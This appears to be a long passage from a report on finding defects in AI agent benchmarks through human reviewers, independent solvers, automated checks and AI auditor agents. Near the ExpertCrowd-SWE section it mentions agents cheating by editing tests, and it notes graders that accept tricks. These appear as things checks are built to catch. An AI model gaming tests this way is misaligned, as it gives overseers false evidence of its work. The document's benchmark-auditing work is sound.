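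Having many authors also limits the damage from one person's misunderstanding, but makes the error harder to find. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks and a rule that one author in twenty misreads. If one author writes all the tasks, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are faulty, but a reviewer who understands the rule can find the error by checking any one of them. If twenty authors write five tasks each and one of them misreads the rule, only five tasks are faulty, but a reviewer who checks 20 tasks at random will miss all five about 32% of the time.

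Keeping the same reviewers while authors come and go might combine variety with consistency. The open-source projects worked roughly like this. At least 80% of the developers in each were newcomers or leavers, and only 8% to 19% ever became continuing contributors. But every module that newcomers worked on also had developers who already knew the project.

Foucault and colleagues looked up the ten longest-staying developers in each of the five open-source projects and found that only two of the 50 contributed in their spare time without any financial interest. Most worked for a company that developed or used the software, or were consultants on it. A benchmark owner who wants reviewers to stay will probably have to pay them between batches of tasks. This evidence is limited, though, because the researchers chose popular, successful projects. Other projects may have had the same mix of people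 and failed.

On one of Fowler's longer projects, describing videos, the reviewers also changed. Managers kept promoting annotators with high scores to reviewing, and sent at least one reviewer back to annotating. Feedback included instructions to replace "red" with "maroon", and Fowler came to see the scoring rules as vague and constantly shifting. She was unhappy with her scores, so her description may be unfair to the reviewers. But new reviewers can't know how their predecessors settled a doubtful case unless someone wrote it down.

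If money is limited, it is probably better spent on keeping a few people who can answer questions and repair tasks than on trying to keep every author. The Avaya study offers some support for this, since departures were associated with more defects and arrivals were not. But if long-serving reviewers misread the guidelines in the same way, they will apply that misreading to every task, and new authors who notice the mistake may be reluctant to contradict the people who decide whether they get paid.

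## Review by people

Keeping experienced reviewers helps only if the way they review tasks can reveal the defects. In the earlier example, where the task is to put the year first in exported invoice dates, a reviewer who reads the files may notice that the tests call a function not named in the instruction. They probably won't notice that the container lacks a library the program needs, because nothing they read looks wrong. A reviewer who attempts the task will find that out within minutes.

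| Kind of review | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads the task | Vague or contradictory wording, tests that plainly go beyond the instruction | Faults that appear only when someone runs the task |
| Several people read it independently | The same kinds of fault, but more of them | Faults that appear only when someone runs the task |
| Someone other than the author solves it | Missing files, wrong answers, unstated requirements | Tests that accept wrong work or reject an approach the solver didn't take |
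| An expert in the field reads it | Wrong answers, unrealistic requirements | Assumptions that everyone in the field shares |
| Someone reads agents' attempts | Correct work that the grader rejects, tricks that it accepts | Faults that no agent has run into |

Experts are the most likely to spot a wrong answer. But if experts leave out context they take for granted when they write a task, as Wang and colleagues suggest, an expert reviewer may fill in that context without noticing it is missing. A second banker from the same firm could find nothing missing from the valuation task, while an outsider who tried to solve it would have to ask which method to use.

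The evidence for these practices is uneven. Many papers describe a careful review without testing whether it works, and those that report numbers usually count the defects reviewers found. Measuring the share they missed requires planting known defects or rechecking accepted tasks with a better method.

### Several readers of the same task

Reviewers who read the same tasks often object to different ones. For *No More, No Less* (2026), four computer scientists each reviewed 89 command-line tasks whose instructions the project had rewritten to leave out details. All four passed 29 tasks and objected to three, but they disagreed on the other 57.

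If all 60 tasks were faulty and every reviewer had the same chance of noticing each faulty task, that chance would be about 46%, and the four reviewers together would have missed five or six more. The reviewers may also have had different standards, in which case some of the 60 tasks were fine.

*EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that use websites in response to first-person video, had two people review the same 40 tasks. Each raised a concern about two tasks, with none in common. They agreed on the other 36 (90%) only because neither had raised a concern about them. If each had picked two tasks at random, they would also have had no overlap about 90% of the time. When reviewers object to few tasks, high agreement is therefore weak evidence that the review works.

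Reviewers' objections are sometimes mistaken. Two people reviewed 186 finance tasks for *VADE* (2026) and reported a substantive problem in 15. One of them then checked these 15 against the source documents and confirmed 12. In nine of the 12, the grading criteria required something the question didn't, such as a subtotal or an additional explanation. A careful reader can find such faults by comparing the question with the criteria.

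### Why more readers can't replace a solver

Suppose each reader catches 60% of defects. If readers' errors are independent, three of them miss 0.4³, or about 6%.

Now suppose that a fifth of the defects can't be seen by reading. A reader who still catches 60% of all defects must be catching 75% of the visible ones. Three readers then miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 21%

Almost all of that is the invisible fifth, so further readers hardly help. Someone who solves the task can help a lot, even if the solver is no better than a reader overall. The last row below assumes a solver who catches 60% of the defects of each kind:

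| Reviewers | Defects missed if all are visible | Defects missed if a fifth are invisible to readers |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 40% | 40% |
| Two readers | 16% | 25% |
| Three readers | 6% | 21% |
| Six readers | 0.4% | 20% |
| Two readers and one solver | 6% | 10% |

Replacing one of three readers with a solver halves the share of missed defects, while doubling the number of readers barely changes it. The figures of 60% and one fifth are only illustrative. Solving a task also takes longer than reading it, often by several hours.

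*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used both AI and human review to screen 1,311 tasks from existing benchmarks that leading agents mostly failed. An AI auditor cut these to 307. Then 14 people with relevant experience reviewed the rest and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four tasks from the benchmark GAIA2, for instance, the grader waited for simulated events that the software never triggered, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

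A panel of senior reviewers chose 100 of the remaining tasks. At least two senior reviewers then re-examined each one with recordings of agents' attempts. They repaired the broken tasks and dropped 18 that stayed broken or became too easy once repaired. Some faults had clearly survived both an AI audit and a human review, but 18% isn't the defect rate, because Shi and colleagues don't report how many tasks were repaired.

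*Benchmark Factory* (2026) turns companies' past code changes into tasks. Three engineers rated 58 of its grader's verdicts after seeing the agent's code, the official code and the grader's reasons. They considered five verdicts wrong, and in all five the grader had failed an agent for lacking details that were not in the task description.

### What carries over from crowdsourcing

Researchers who pay crowds to label data hide test questions among the real ones, take majority votes and estimate each worker's error rate. These methods rely on many people answering the same question from a fixed list of options. They don't suit task writing, because two authors will write different tasks and there is no agreement to measure. They can help with review, where people judge a task "sound" or "defective", but each method needs some changes.

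Projects can directly measure how well a reviewer detects defects by planting some in the tasks, much as researchers use hidden test questions whose answers they already know. However, agent tasks take so long to review that few projects have time for enough of these checks. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 26% to 88%. The planted defects will also be of kinds the organizers already know about.

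Majority voting is a poor rule for finding defects, because reviewers often overlook them. If three reviewers each independently catch 60% of defects, a majority vote catches only 65%, whereas acting on any objection catches 94%. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, at least one of the three will object to 27% of them. An objection should therefore lead to a second review instead of automatic removal, unless the project has tasks to spare.

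The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a more refined method in 1979. Their model gives each reviewer a separate error rate for defective and for sound tasks. Nobody knows at first which tasks are defective, so the calculation starts from a guess, such as the majority verdict. It estimates the reviewers' error rates from that guess, uses those rates to update the probability that each task is defective, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The probability that a task is defective is

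dD / (dD + (1 − d)S)

where d is the share of all tasks that are defective, D is the probability of the observed verdicts if this task is defective, and S is their probability if it is sound.

Suppose that 20% of tasks are defective. Maria flags 80% of defective tasks and 5% of sound ones, while Tom flags 50% and 30%. The probability that only Maria flags a task is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if the task is defective and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 if it is sound, so a task that only she flags has a 74% chance of being defective. If only Tom flags it, the chance is 8%, but a majority vote would treat both cases as ties.

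Multiplying the two reviewers' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the task's true state. Invisible defects break this assumption. If four readers keep passing tasks that a solver keeps finding broken, the calculation is likely to assign the solver a high false-alarm rate. The method also needs many overlapping verdicts, and a benchmark with 120 tasks and two reviews of each provides only 240 verdicts.

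### An experiment on feedback to writers

Reviewers can also improve the tasks that authors write next. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomized trial on Mechanical Turk. Workers read short passages and wrote multiple-choice questions about them that were meant to be hard for the language models of the time but answerable by people.

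One group wrote questions, and another also had to explain what made each question hard. The other two groups took a tutorial and went through three practice rounds. They received feedback after each round, and only the best writers continued. In one of these groups, three experts graded the questions. In the other, experts graded the first round and the best-scoring workers graded the later ones.

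The comparison below uses only questions on which everyone who checked the answer agreed, to limit the effect of ambiguous questions. The human lead is people's accuracy minus a model's accuracy.

| Group | Human lead over RoBERTa | Human lead over UnifiedQA | Cost per question | Questions discarded as invalid or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 | 4.2% |
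| Writing with explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 | 6.3% |
| Feedback from other workers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 | 3.5% |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $4.23, with experts' time | 5.1% |

Expert feedback produced the hardest questions and cost less than feedback from other workers. The experts also agreed with one another much more than the workers did, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

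In a sample of 100 written explanations, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and most of those were trivial. A form that makes task authors justify their grader could collect similar answers if nobody reads it.

The trial is better evidence about difficulty than about defects. The checkers discarded about as many questions from the expert-feedback group as from the group that only wrote questions, so the feedback didn't obviously make questions more valid. The checkers were crowd workers too and may have missed subtle faults. Agent tasks are much harder to write, so feedback could help more, but reviewers could also miss more.

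### The 2024 review of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually informative review, because later audits checked the tasks that passed it. The company hired 93 developers with Python experience to examine 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. Its engineers first labeled 50 tasks themselves and used these to test and train the developers.

Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the problem description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They could also report any other serious problem. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one of them was enough to remove the task.

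The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks for serious problems and left about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of these, including as many as possible that seemed likely to take more than an hour. It expected this process to remove some good tasks, but considered that worthwhile for a set it could trust.

Epoch AI, a research organization, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one. It also noted that each project's maintainers had accepted every code change. But the maintainers were judging a repair to their own program and had no reason to ask whether a stranger could have produced it from the problem report alone. OpenAI's 2026 audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks.

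One reason is that so many of the original tasks were defective. If all of the roughly 1,160 removed tasks were defective, along with 16% of the 540 that passed, the review missed only about 7% of the defective tasks. If half of the removed tasks were sound, it missed about 13%. It may have missed more, since the 2026 audit examined only part of the benchmark. Even so, a fairly sensitive review can leave one in six of the remaining tasks defective if most of the original tasks were defective.

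The review also relied on reading. The developers estimated how long a solution would take, but the procedure didn't require them to write one. A reader can easily miss the one unexplained function name in the pylint task's tests. Anyone who had solved the task from the instruction and then run the tests would almost certainly have gotten an error.

The developers' unfamiliarity with the projects may have made this worse. They had time to get to know each program but weren't necessarily experts in it. In the SymPy task, a reviewer had to recognize that some tests concerned two other mathematical problems, which is difficult without knowing that part of the library.

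Both rated criteria on the form covered tasks that are unfair to the solver. The only place to report tests that are too easy to pass was under "other major issues", so the developers probably gave them less thought. This may be why tasks with weak tests, like those UTBoost later found, passed the review.

The 2026 auditors had the help of a strong model and started from tasks it kept failing. In August 2024 the best agents solved only about 20% of SWE-bench, so an agent's failure gave reviewers little reason to suspect the task.

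### METR's independent solves

For most tasks in its bounty program, METR required the author to find an independent tester to solve the task. The tester needed a fair amount of skill in the field, such as a few years of experience for a programming task. The tester worked with the same files, software and restrictions as an agent, and could know nothing about the task's solution or purpose beyond what was in the instructions.

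Testers timed themselves, pausing the timer for breaks and long-running programs. They logged their progress about every half hour and after each milestone, and on programming tasks they regularly saved versions of their code. METR encouraged them to use AI tools, as long as they recorded which ones. Afterward, the testers answered review questions.

The log can help locate a fault that a final score alone wouldn't show. If a tester spends four hours of a six-hour task trying to install a program, the task is probably measuring something its author didn't intend.

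For tasks too long to test in full, METR accepted an "expedited" check. The tester read the instruction, explored the container, noted anything confusing or missing, and described how they would approach the problem. The task author could then provide hints or partial solutions to save time. This check can find missing files and unclear wording with little effort. It is much less likely to reveal that the grader rejects a different correct approach, because the hints steer the tester toward the author's own.

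When METR waived the full solve for a task already used elsewhere, such as homework, the author still had to start the task in its container, submit several solutions and confirm that each got the expected score. Ideally, these included an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best available. This check is stricter than an independent solve in one respect, because a solver who submits only correct work does not find out whether the grader also accepts wrong work. But authors who do the check themselves do not notice their own unstated assumptions.

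METR's guide doesn't report how many defects each option found, so this comparison is based on how the checks work. The solves for APEX-Agents come closer to a measurement because they tested tasks that had already passed review.

Reviewers who see the official answer before solving a task may accept it even if it is wrong. To prevent this, *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, has at least two reviewers solve each task and lock in their answers before they see the reference answer. All their answers must match the reference, and the reviewers must agree on grading details such as rounding. Otherwise, someone else repairs the task and the same reviewers check the new version. This is a sensible design, and the benchmark's owners could use the locked answers to calculate how often a reference was wrong.

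### What reviewers reject

Rejection records give some idea of how many defects tasks contain before review. *AcademiClaw* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 230 tasks from undergraduates taking a course on language models. The students were unpaid volunteers who based the tasks on their own homework, research and competitions, and also wrote the programs that grade the results. Two experts independently reviewed each surviving candidate and settled disagreements by discussion, and the project accepted 80 of the 230.

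| Reason for rejection | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The rubric is too coarse, open to tricks or gives inconsistent scores | 57 |
| The prompt is ambiguous or doesn't specify what to deliver | 34 |
| The task is trivial or ill-posed | 28 |
| The benchmark has too many tasks in the same field | 18 |
| Other people can't reproduce the environment | 13 |

Faults in rubrics, prompts and environments account for 104 tasks, or 45% of all submissions. The true share of faulty submissions was probably higher, because students could revise a task when an expert found its scoring unreliable, and some revised tasks may be among the 80.

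The student volunteers weren't paid per task, so piece rates can't explain these defects. Inexperience is a more likely cause, since writing a reliable grader for open-ended work is hard. Each student also had to confirm that an AI agent had failed the task or needed a lot of help, which would have favored broken tasks. The volunteers may have spent less time on their tasks than paid authors would, but the records don't include their hours.

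Some accepted tasks may still have faults. All six models that Lu and colleagues tested scored exactly 25 out of 100 on one debugging task and 70 on a task about merging models. The models may have made equal progress, but a faulty or very coarse rubric would also produce identical scores.

*SkillsBench* (2026) also rejected most submissions, accepting 87 of 400 (22%). But *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of command-line tasks, rejected only about 25% of the tasks it reviewed.

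These rates are a poor measure of defects, because many rejected tasks work. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues classified 555 rejected submissions to Terminal-Bench 3 and found that the most common reason for rejection was that the task was too easy. AcademiClaw's breakdown by cause is therefore more useful than a low acceptance rate, which organizers often present as a sign of quality.

### Choosing the reviewers

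*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sought an expert in a closely related field to review each of its physics research tasks. It drew these experts from its contributors, who could become reviewers once one of their tasks had passed a general quality check. Each new reviewer had a one-on-one introduction, and the organizers audited their first review. About 47% of the reviewers were PhD students and 37% already had a doctorate.

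Reviewers also examined at least three attempts by agents. Common problems included instructions that agents misunderstood and numerical tolerances so tight that a correct physical model would fail. A six-person team made the final decisions and accepted 56 of 182 submissions.

Contributors are well-informed reviewers because they know both the physics and how to build a task. But they have all learned the same conventions from the organizers, so if those conventions are wrong, they may all miss the same fault.

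*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts more emphasis on independence. After an AI agent has checked a task, two randomly selected people review it separately, and both must accept it. Task authors therefore can't choose a lenient friend as a reviewer. However, because the benchmark covers 89 professional roles, from accounting to chip design, a random reviewer may not know the task's field unless the organizers draw from people who do.

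The amount of material makes these reviews difficult. Each of the 120 tasks has five levels and an average of about 200 files, and each level has an average of about 27 grading criteria. An agent passes a level only if it meets every criterion. If just 1% of the criteria were wrong, and the errors were spread at random, about 24% of levels would contain at least one. At two minutes per criterion, a reviewer would need about four and a half hours to check one task's criteria, not counting time spent solving the task.

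In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), an expert submits a project, and engineers turn it into a runnable task, try it out and return it to the expert if something is missing. A committee of experts then checks the reference output and whether the grading is too strict or too lenient. This process gives experts a chance to catch misunderstandings in the handover, like the one in the valuation example. At the time of the paper, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for the committee's check.

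*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) had a separate panel of four experts review all 138 tasks and sent back any task that they didn't unanimously approve. This rule acts on every reviewer's objections if the four decide independently, but on far fewer if they first discuss the task and defer to the most confident person.

None of these projects measured what share of defects its reviewers missed, so the case for one-on-one training, random assignment, expert committees and unanimous approval is based on their design.

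### Reviewers as workers

Reviewers face many of the same pressures as authors. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 per task. That is $120 an hour if they read the task for half an hour, but $20 an hour if they spend three hours solving it. The reviewer therefore has good reason to only read the task, even if the owner would prefer that they solve it, and the owner may not be able to tell from an approval which they did. Hourly pay removes this incentive, as long as the project allows enough hours.

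*Terminal-Bench-LILT* reports that detailed review takes substantial time and sustained attention, and its developers built AI agents to help. *GameDevBench* (2026), a set of game development tasks, advises reviewers that the best way to find errors is to do the task. It also limits repairs to 5 to 15 minutes per task. Reviewers can mark anything that would take longer as "Blocked", so they don't have to choose between unpaid work and approving a task they know is broken. The five-minute rule for Humanity's Last Exam was riskier because it limited how thoroughly reviewers checked answers, rather than how long they spent on repairs.

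Reviewers often have to do more work to object to a task than to approve it. Reviewers for *EgoUseBench* and *No More, No Less* had to write an explanation when they reported a problem or were unsure, but not when they passed a task. The explanations help whoever repairs the task, but the extra work may discourage reviewers from reporting problems, as a similar requirement seems to have done in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

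If reviewers had to give evidence for approvals as well as rejections, the two decisions would take more similar amounts of work. Reviewers for *SkillsBench* run several agents on each task and, whether they approve or reject it, write a report on the reference solution, the agents' pass rates and the reasons for their failures. Reviewers for *DataSpace* must submit their own answer to a task before they can approve it.

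A reviewer who depends on the author has a reason to be lenient. METR's testers, for example, could share the author's bounty. Reviewers for FrontierPhysics were also contributors, and in a small field they might later need a favorable review from the person whose task they are judging. The organizers' final check reduces this risk. Keeping authors and reviewers anonymous to each other could reduce it further, though specialists can often guess whose research a task is based on.

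Paying a bonus for each reported defect would correct the leniency but encourage false alarms. Even in the *VADE* review, which had no such bonus reported, one in five flagged tasks turned out to be fine. It would be safer to pay the bonus only for defects that someone else confirms, on top of an hourly wage so that reviewers with mostly sound tasks don't lose out.

The owner can also check the reviewers by having independent solvers attempt a random sample of approved tasks. If solvers tried 40 of 400 approved tasks and found four defective, the defect rate among all 400 would probably be between 3% and 24%. That range is too wide to rank individual reviewers, but it could be enough for the owner to conclude that the review needs more time.

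## Checks run by software and by AI auditors

Human review is expensive, so most projects benefit from running automated checks first. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* orders its four layers of review by cost. Software checks the files, the container and the reference solution each time an author submits a change, and people review only the tasks that pass.

### Checks that need no judgment

The simplest checks confirm that the reference solution earns full marks and that an agent that does nothing earns none. Running the reference solution in a clean container exposes a missing library, a time limit too short for the author's method, or a test that contradicts the author's answer. But a grader that accepts only the author's solution also passes this check.

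The do-nothing check exposes graders that reward inaction, like the one on τ-bench, but it misses a grader that accepts any file with the right name, because an agent that does nothing never creates the file.

Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 22 failed the tests for their tasks. Another ten produced no pass or fail result, and one container didn't build. Some of these failures may come from the researchers' setup rather than the tasks, as nearly all the failures did in Kim's first run of DeepSWE.

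A task can also be faulty even when its reference solution passes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer vetted tasks for training a model, reference solutions don't always take the routes an agent might find and can hide problems with the environment. For example, a reference solution that copies a finished program into place will pass even if the container lacks the compiler an agent would need to build it.

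Software can test an environment's tools by calling each one and comparing the data before and after. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits four benchmarks for tools that don't make the changes they are described as making. In MedAgentBench, where agents work with patient records, the function for writing to a record changes nothing. A grader that checks only the agent's request will still pass the reference solution.

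To look for weak tests, Zhang and colleagues damaged the finished work of reference solutions, for instance by deleting a line or reversing a comparison. On the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks where the reference solution worked, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged versions. A manual check found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, including 15 in which the damage had no effect. The other ten accepted versions were wrong and revealed weak tests in six tasks. Without the manual check, the researchers would have reported more than four times as many wrong solutions passing as they actually found.

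### ExpertCrowd-SWE

ExpertCrowd-SWE, the set of 100 coding tasks from the freelance network Toptal, combines most of these checks. Authors first submit a draft that specifies the exact version of the code, the instruction and the planned checks. They can't start building the task until a reviewer approves the draft. Reviewers reject drafts that prescribe an implementation, rely only on an AI judge or pose a problem the author hasn't solved. An author with a bad idea therefore finds out after writing a short draft instead of after days of work.

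The author then builds the task and runs a leading model on it five times. If all five runs score zero, someone has to investigate, because a broken grader would also produce all zeros.

Every time software builds the task's container, it grades the reference solution, the untouched code, and a copy of the code changed only by an added comment. The build fails unless the reference solution passes every criterion and the other two fail every criterion. Checking each criterion separately matters because an agent could otherwise get partial credit for a criterion the untouched code already met.

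Under this rule, a criterion such as "the export still contains every column" can't carry any weight, because it passes on untouched code. Vrdoljak and colleagues handle such conditions with gates, which give no credit but reduce the score to zero if the agent breaks something. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates. On the others, an agent may be able to damage existing features without penalty, unless a criterion happens to test those features together with the new one.

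The grader also has to classify extra solutions correctly on some tasks:

| Extra solution | Required result | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A valid alternative | Pass | 35 |
| A deliberate cheat, such as editing the tests | Fail | 30 |
| A lazy or empty attempt | Low score | 42 |

The alternative solutions test for the fault that running the reference solution can't reveal, but 65 tasks have none. An author who writes an alternative may repeat the assumptions behind the reference solution.

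Agents' results provide some independent evidence about whether the graders work. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, so those graders can give full credit to solutions the task's author didn't write. But all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on a task involving a compiler called CirC. The task may just be very hard, but a faulty grader could produce the same scores.

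Vrdoljak and colleagues list reasons for 13 rejected submissions. In four cases the author had never tested the reference solution, and in three the grader was weak, broken or purely subjective. One task was impossible. A hurried author might well skip the test run, and the automatic build prevents that.

Thirty-nine engineers contributed tasks, but 17 of them wrote the final 100, an average of about six each. The other 22 may have done poor work, run out of time or written tasks that were too easy for the models, since the project selected for difficulty. With so few authors, one person's misunderstanding could affect several tasks.

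Toptal has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the services of the engineers who wrote the tasks. Everyone who wrote the paper works for its ExpertCrowd business. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders but have not yet reported one. The checks are well designed, but it is unclear how many defects remain.

### How an auditor agent works

An auditor agent looks for faults that only someone who understands the task would recognize. Auto Benchmark Audit, the system that Wang and colleagues ran on 168 benchmarks, works in four steps:

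1. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and writes a script that puts every task into the same format. Each record contains the instruction and the locations of the reference solution, tests and environment, with notes on how the grading works.
2. The auditor agent starts a fresh session for each task and opens these files. In static mode it has only the files. In trajectory mode it also has recordings of agents' attempts and the output of the tests.
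3. It compares what the instruction says with what the tests require, and rates any gap as 0 (no issue), 1 (minor) or 2 (major).
4. It reports each issue with the files that support it, the likely effect on grading and a suggested repair.

On the severity scale, for example, an instruction that refers to a website as it was on some past date but includes no copy is a minor issue if standard tools can recover the old version and a major one if they can't. An instruction that is vague but has an obvious meaning to people in the field scores 0.

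Averaged over several benchmarks, static mode, which uses only the files, gave a major rating to just 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found with recordings of agent runs. Files can't show that a website has changed or that a program crashes halfway through. But they are enough to reveal some faults, and auditors can check them before anyone pays for agent runs.

A static audit costs about $0.60 per task on average, ranging from $0.40 to $0.80 across six benchmarks. Auditing 500 tasks therefore costs about $300, much less than paying an engineer to spend an hour on each.

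*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler auditor called BenchGuard. It puts the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment into a single prompt and asks a model to find contradictions among them. Separate software checks run alongside the model. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive of the five models tried, cost about $0.12 per task.

### How many known defects auditors find

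To measure how well an auditor works, researchers need a list of defects that someone else has found. Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from repairs that Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers had proposed for 22 tasks, and checked how many their auditor had found in trajectory mode.

They also ran static audits on two scientific benchmarks that Tu and colleagues had used. Experts had revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks in BixBench, and Tu and colleagues broke those revisions down into 24 issues. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had 12 defects that its creators had confirmed.

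In the table below, recall is the share of known issues the auditor found, and precision is the share of its findings that match a known issue. The figures outside parentheses count only strict matches, where the finding has the same cause as the known issue. The figures in parentheses also count partial matches, where the auditor identified the right area but not the exact fault. Both auditors used Claude Opus 4.6.

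| Benchmark | Auditor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 66.7% (81.0%) | 58.3% (70.8%) |
| BixBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5% (79.2%) | 50.0% (71.4%) |
| BixBench | BenchGuard | 54.2% (79.2%) | 38.7% (67.7%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83.3% (91.7%) | 40.7% (51.9%) |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 83.3% (91.7%) | Not given (58.1%) |

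The Terminal-Bench result is the most useful, because the maintainers repaired the tasks without seeing the audit. But Wang and colleagues left out four of the 22 tasks, in which the maintainers had changed only the resources or the reference solution. One of these had too little memory, which can make a correct solution fail. If each of the four counted as one missed issue, strict recall would be 56%.

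The ScienceAgentBench result is much weaker evidence of recall than the BixBench result. Tu and colleagues found the 12 defects through their own auditing, so the list can't include any defect that their method couldn't find. The BixBench experts worked independently of BenchGuard, although several of its developers are at Phylo, the company that released the revised tasks.

The BixBench figures don't establish that Auto Benchmark Audit is better than BenchGuard either. The difference in strict recall is two issues out of 24, and an AI model decides what counts as a match. When Tu and colleagues tried three different models as the judge, the number of issues found by at least one of their five auditing models ranged from 17 to 20.

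More evidence doesn't always help an AI auditor find defects. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects when it had agents' full programs, and 10 without them. On BixBench, it found 8 of the 24 issues when it had short summaries of agents' work, and 13 without them.

### False alarms and prevalence

Precision measured against an incomplete list of defects is a lower bound, because a real defect that nobody has listed counts as a false alarm. Fourteen of the auditor's 24 findings on Terminal-Bench are strict matches to listed defects, so its measured precision is 58.3%. If half of the other ten findings were also real defects, its precision would be 79%.

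The auditor flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' repairs had not touched, seven of them for major issues. Wang and colleagues reviewed the auditor's 11 findings on those seven tasks by hand and fully agreed with eight.

But the lower bound applies only to the findings that the researchers scored. On BixBench, they calculated precision from the 17 tasks that experts had revised, where a finding was most likely to be right. Across all 50 tasks, BenchGuard produced 66 findings with Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty-one matched an expert's revision at least partly, and Tu and colleagues considered five more to be strong possible defects. Together, these make up 39% of the findings, well below the 67.7% in the table. Most of the rest concerned scoring issues with no evidence of harm, defensible scientific choices or minor clarifications.

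Someone therefore has to review an auditor's findings before anyone repairs or removes a task. One finding that a human reviewer rejected concerned a task about AI models. The auditor had flagged, as a major issue, that the grader accepted only an unofficial source for one of the models.

False alarms also distort estimates of how many tasks are defective. Suppose an auditor catches two-thirds of defective tasks and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones:

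| Tasks that are defective | Tasks the auditor flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2% | 21% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 60% |
| 30% | 23.5% | 85% |

The same auditor makes a nearly clean benchmark look three times worse than it is and a bad one look better.

Multiplying the flagged share by precision corrects for false alarms, and dividing by recall corrects for missed problems. The audit of 168 benchmarks flagged 25.7% of tasks for major issues. With the 73% full agreement from the human review as precision and the 66.7% from Terminal-Bench as recall, the corrected share is about 28%, close to the original because the two corrections nearly cancel. This estimate is rough because the human reviewers examined individual issues from only 12 well-known benchmarks, and the recall figure comes from one benchmark where the auditor had recordings.

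### COBA and Benchmark Factory

*AgentSuite*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, includes an auditing pipeline called COBA that combines fixed rules with AI review. COBA looks for mismatches between the user's request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules. Its developers report that it closely matches expert reviewers, but their lay summary gives no figures for recall or false alarms. COBA is therefore better evidence that other researchers find this approach promising than of how well the approach works.

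*Benchmark Factory*, a system built at Meta, checks a benchmark as a whole by how models score on it. An AI agent selects past code changes as tasks and runs several models on them. It accepts the benchmark only if models known to be stronger pass clearly more tasks than weaker ones and every model passes between 10% and 85% of the tasks. Otherwise, the agent changes the selection of tasks or other settings and tries again.

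The developers tested these rules on benchmarks they had deliberately broken. Tasks that were too easy failed the rules, as did a grader that compared each solution with the wrong reference. A grader that read only the agent's own account of its work ranked the models correctly, but it passed nearly every attempt, which exceeded the 85% limit.

A defect that lowers every model's score equally can get through these checks. The three engineers who checked the grader's verdicts also rated 30 tasks from the accepted benchmarks. Their average rating for task quality was 2.3 out of 3, but they rated six tasks poor, four of them because the description was unclear or incomplete. With a sample this small, the share of poor tasks could be from about 8% to 39%. Only one engineer rated each task, so it is impossible to tell how much the engineers would have disagreed.

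During development, one model scored zero because its name in the configuration was invalid. The agent in charge mistakenly concluded that the model was weak and lowered the pass mark for all models. Meta's developers later withdrew the resulting benchmark, and they now require the agent to check that the models ran before it interprets their scores.

### Shared blind spots

An auditor agent is usually the same kind of model as the models being tested. If the author's answer contains a mistake that models commonly make, the auditor will probably approve it. This is a particular risk when the author has asked a chatbot for the answer. The auditor may also object to a correct answer because models tend to get that task wrong, and removing the task would make models look better.

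The BixBench results suggest that different models miss different issues. At least one of the five models exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues, but the best single model found only 13. Only 11 were identified by three or more models, so requiring a majority would discard many real defects. GPT-5.4 was the only model to report that an AI judge was biased toward one way of solving a task. Using models from several companies seems worthwhile, especially since running all five on 50 tasks cost less than $15.

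Models can catch errors that human reviewers miss. One ScienceAgentBench instruction named a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution used one recorded at 100 hertz. The task had passed several rounds of human review. On BixBench, all five models flagged a reference program that discarded two samples, a step missing from the agent's instructions. The experts hadn't flagged it, perhaps because they filled in the missing context themselves.

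Auditors can also use specialist knowledge. Wang and colleagues' system detected that an art question gave "royal palace" as the original location of a fresco that Fra Angelico painted for a convent. A model that didn't recognize the painting would have had no basis for flagging the error.

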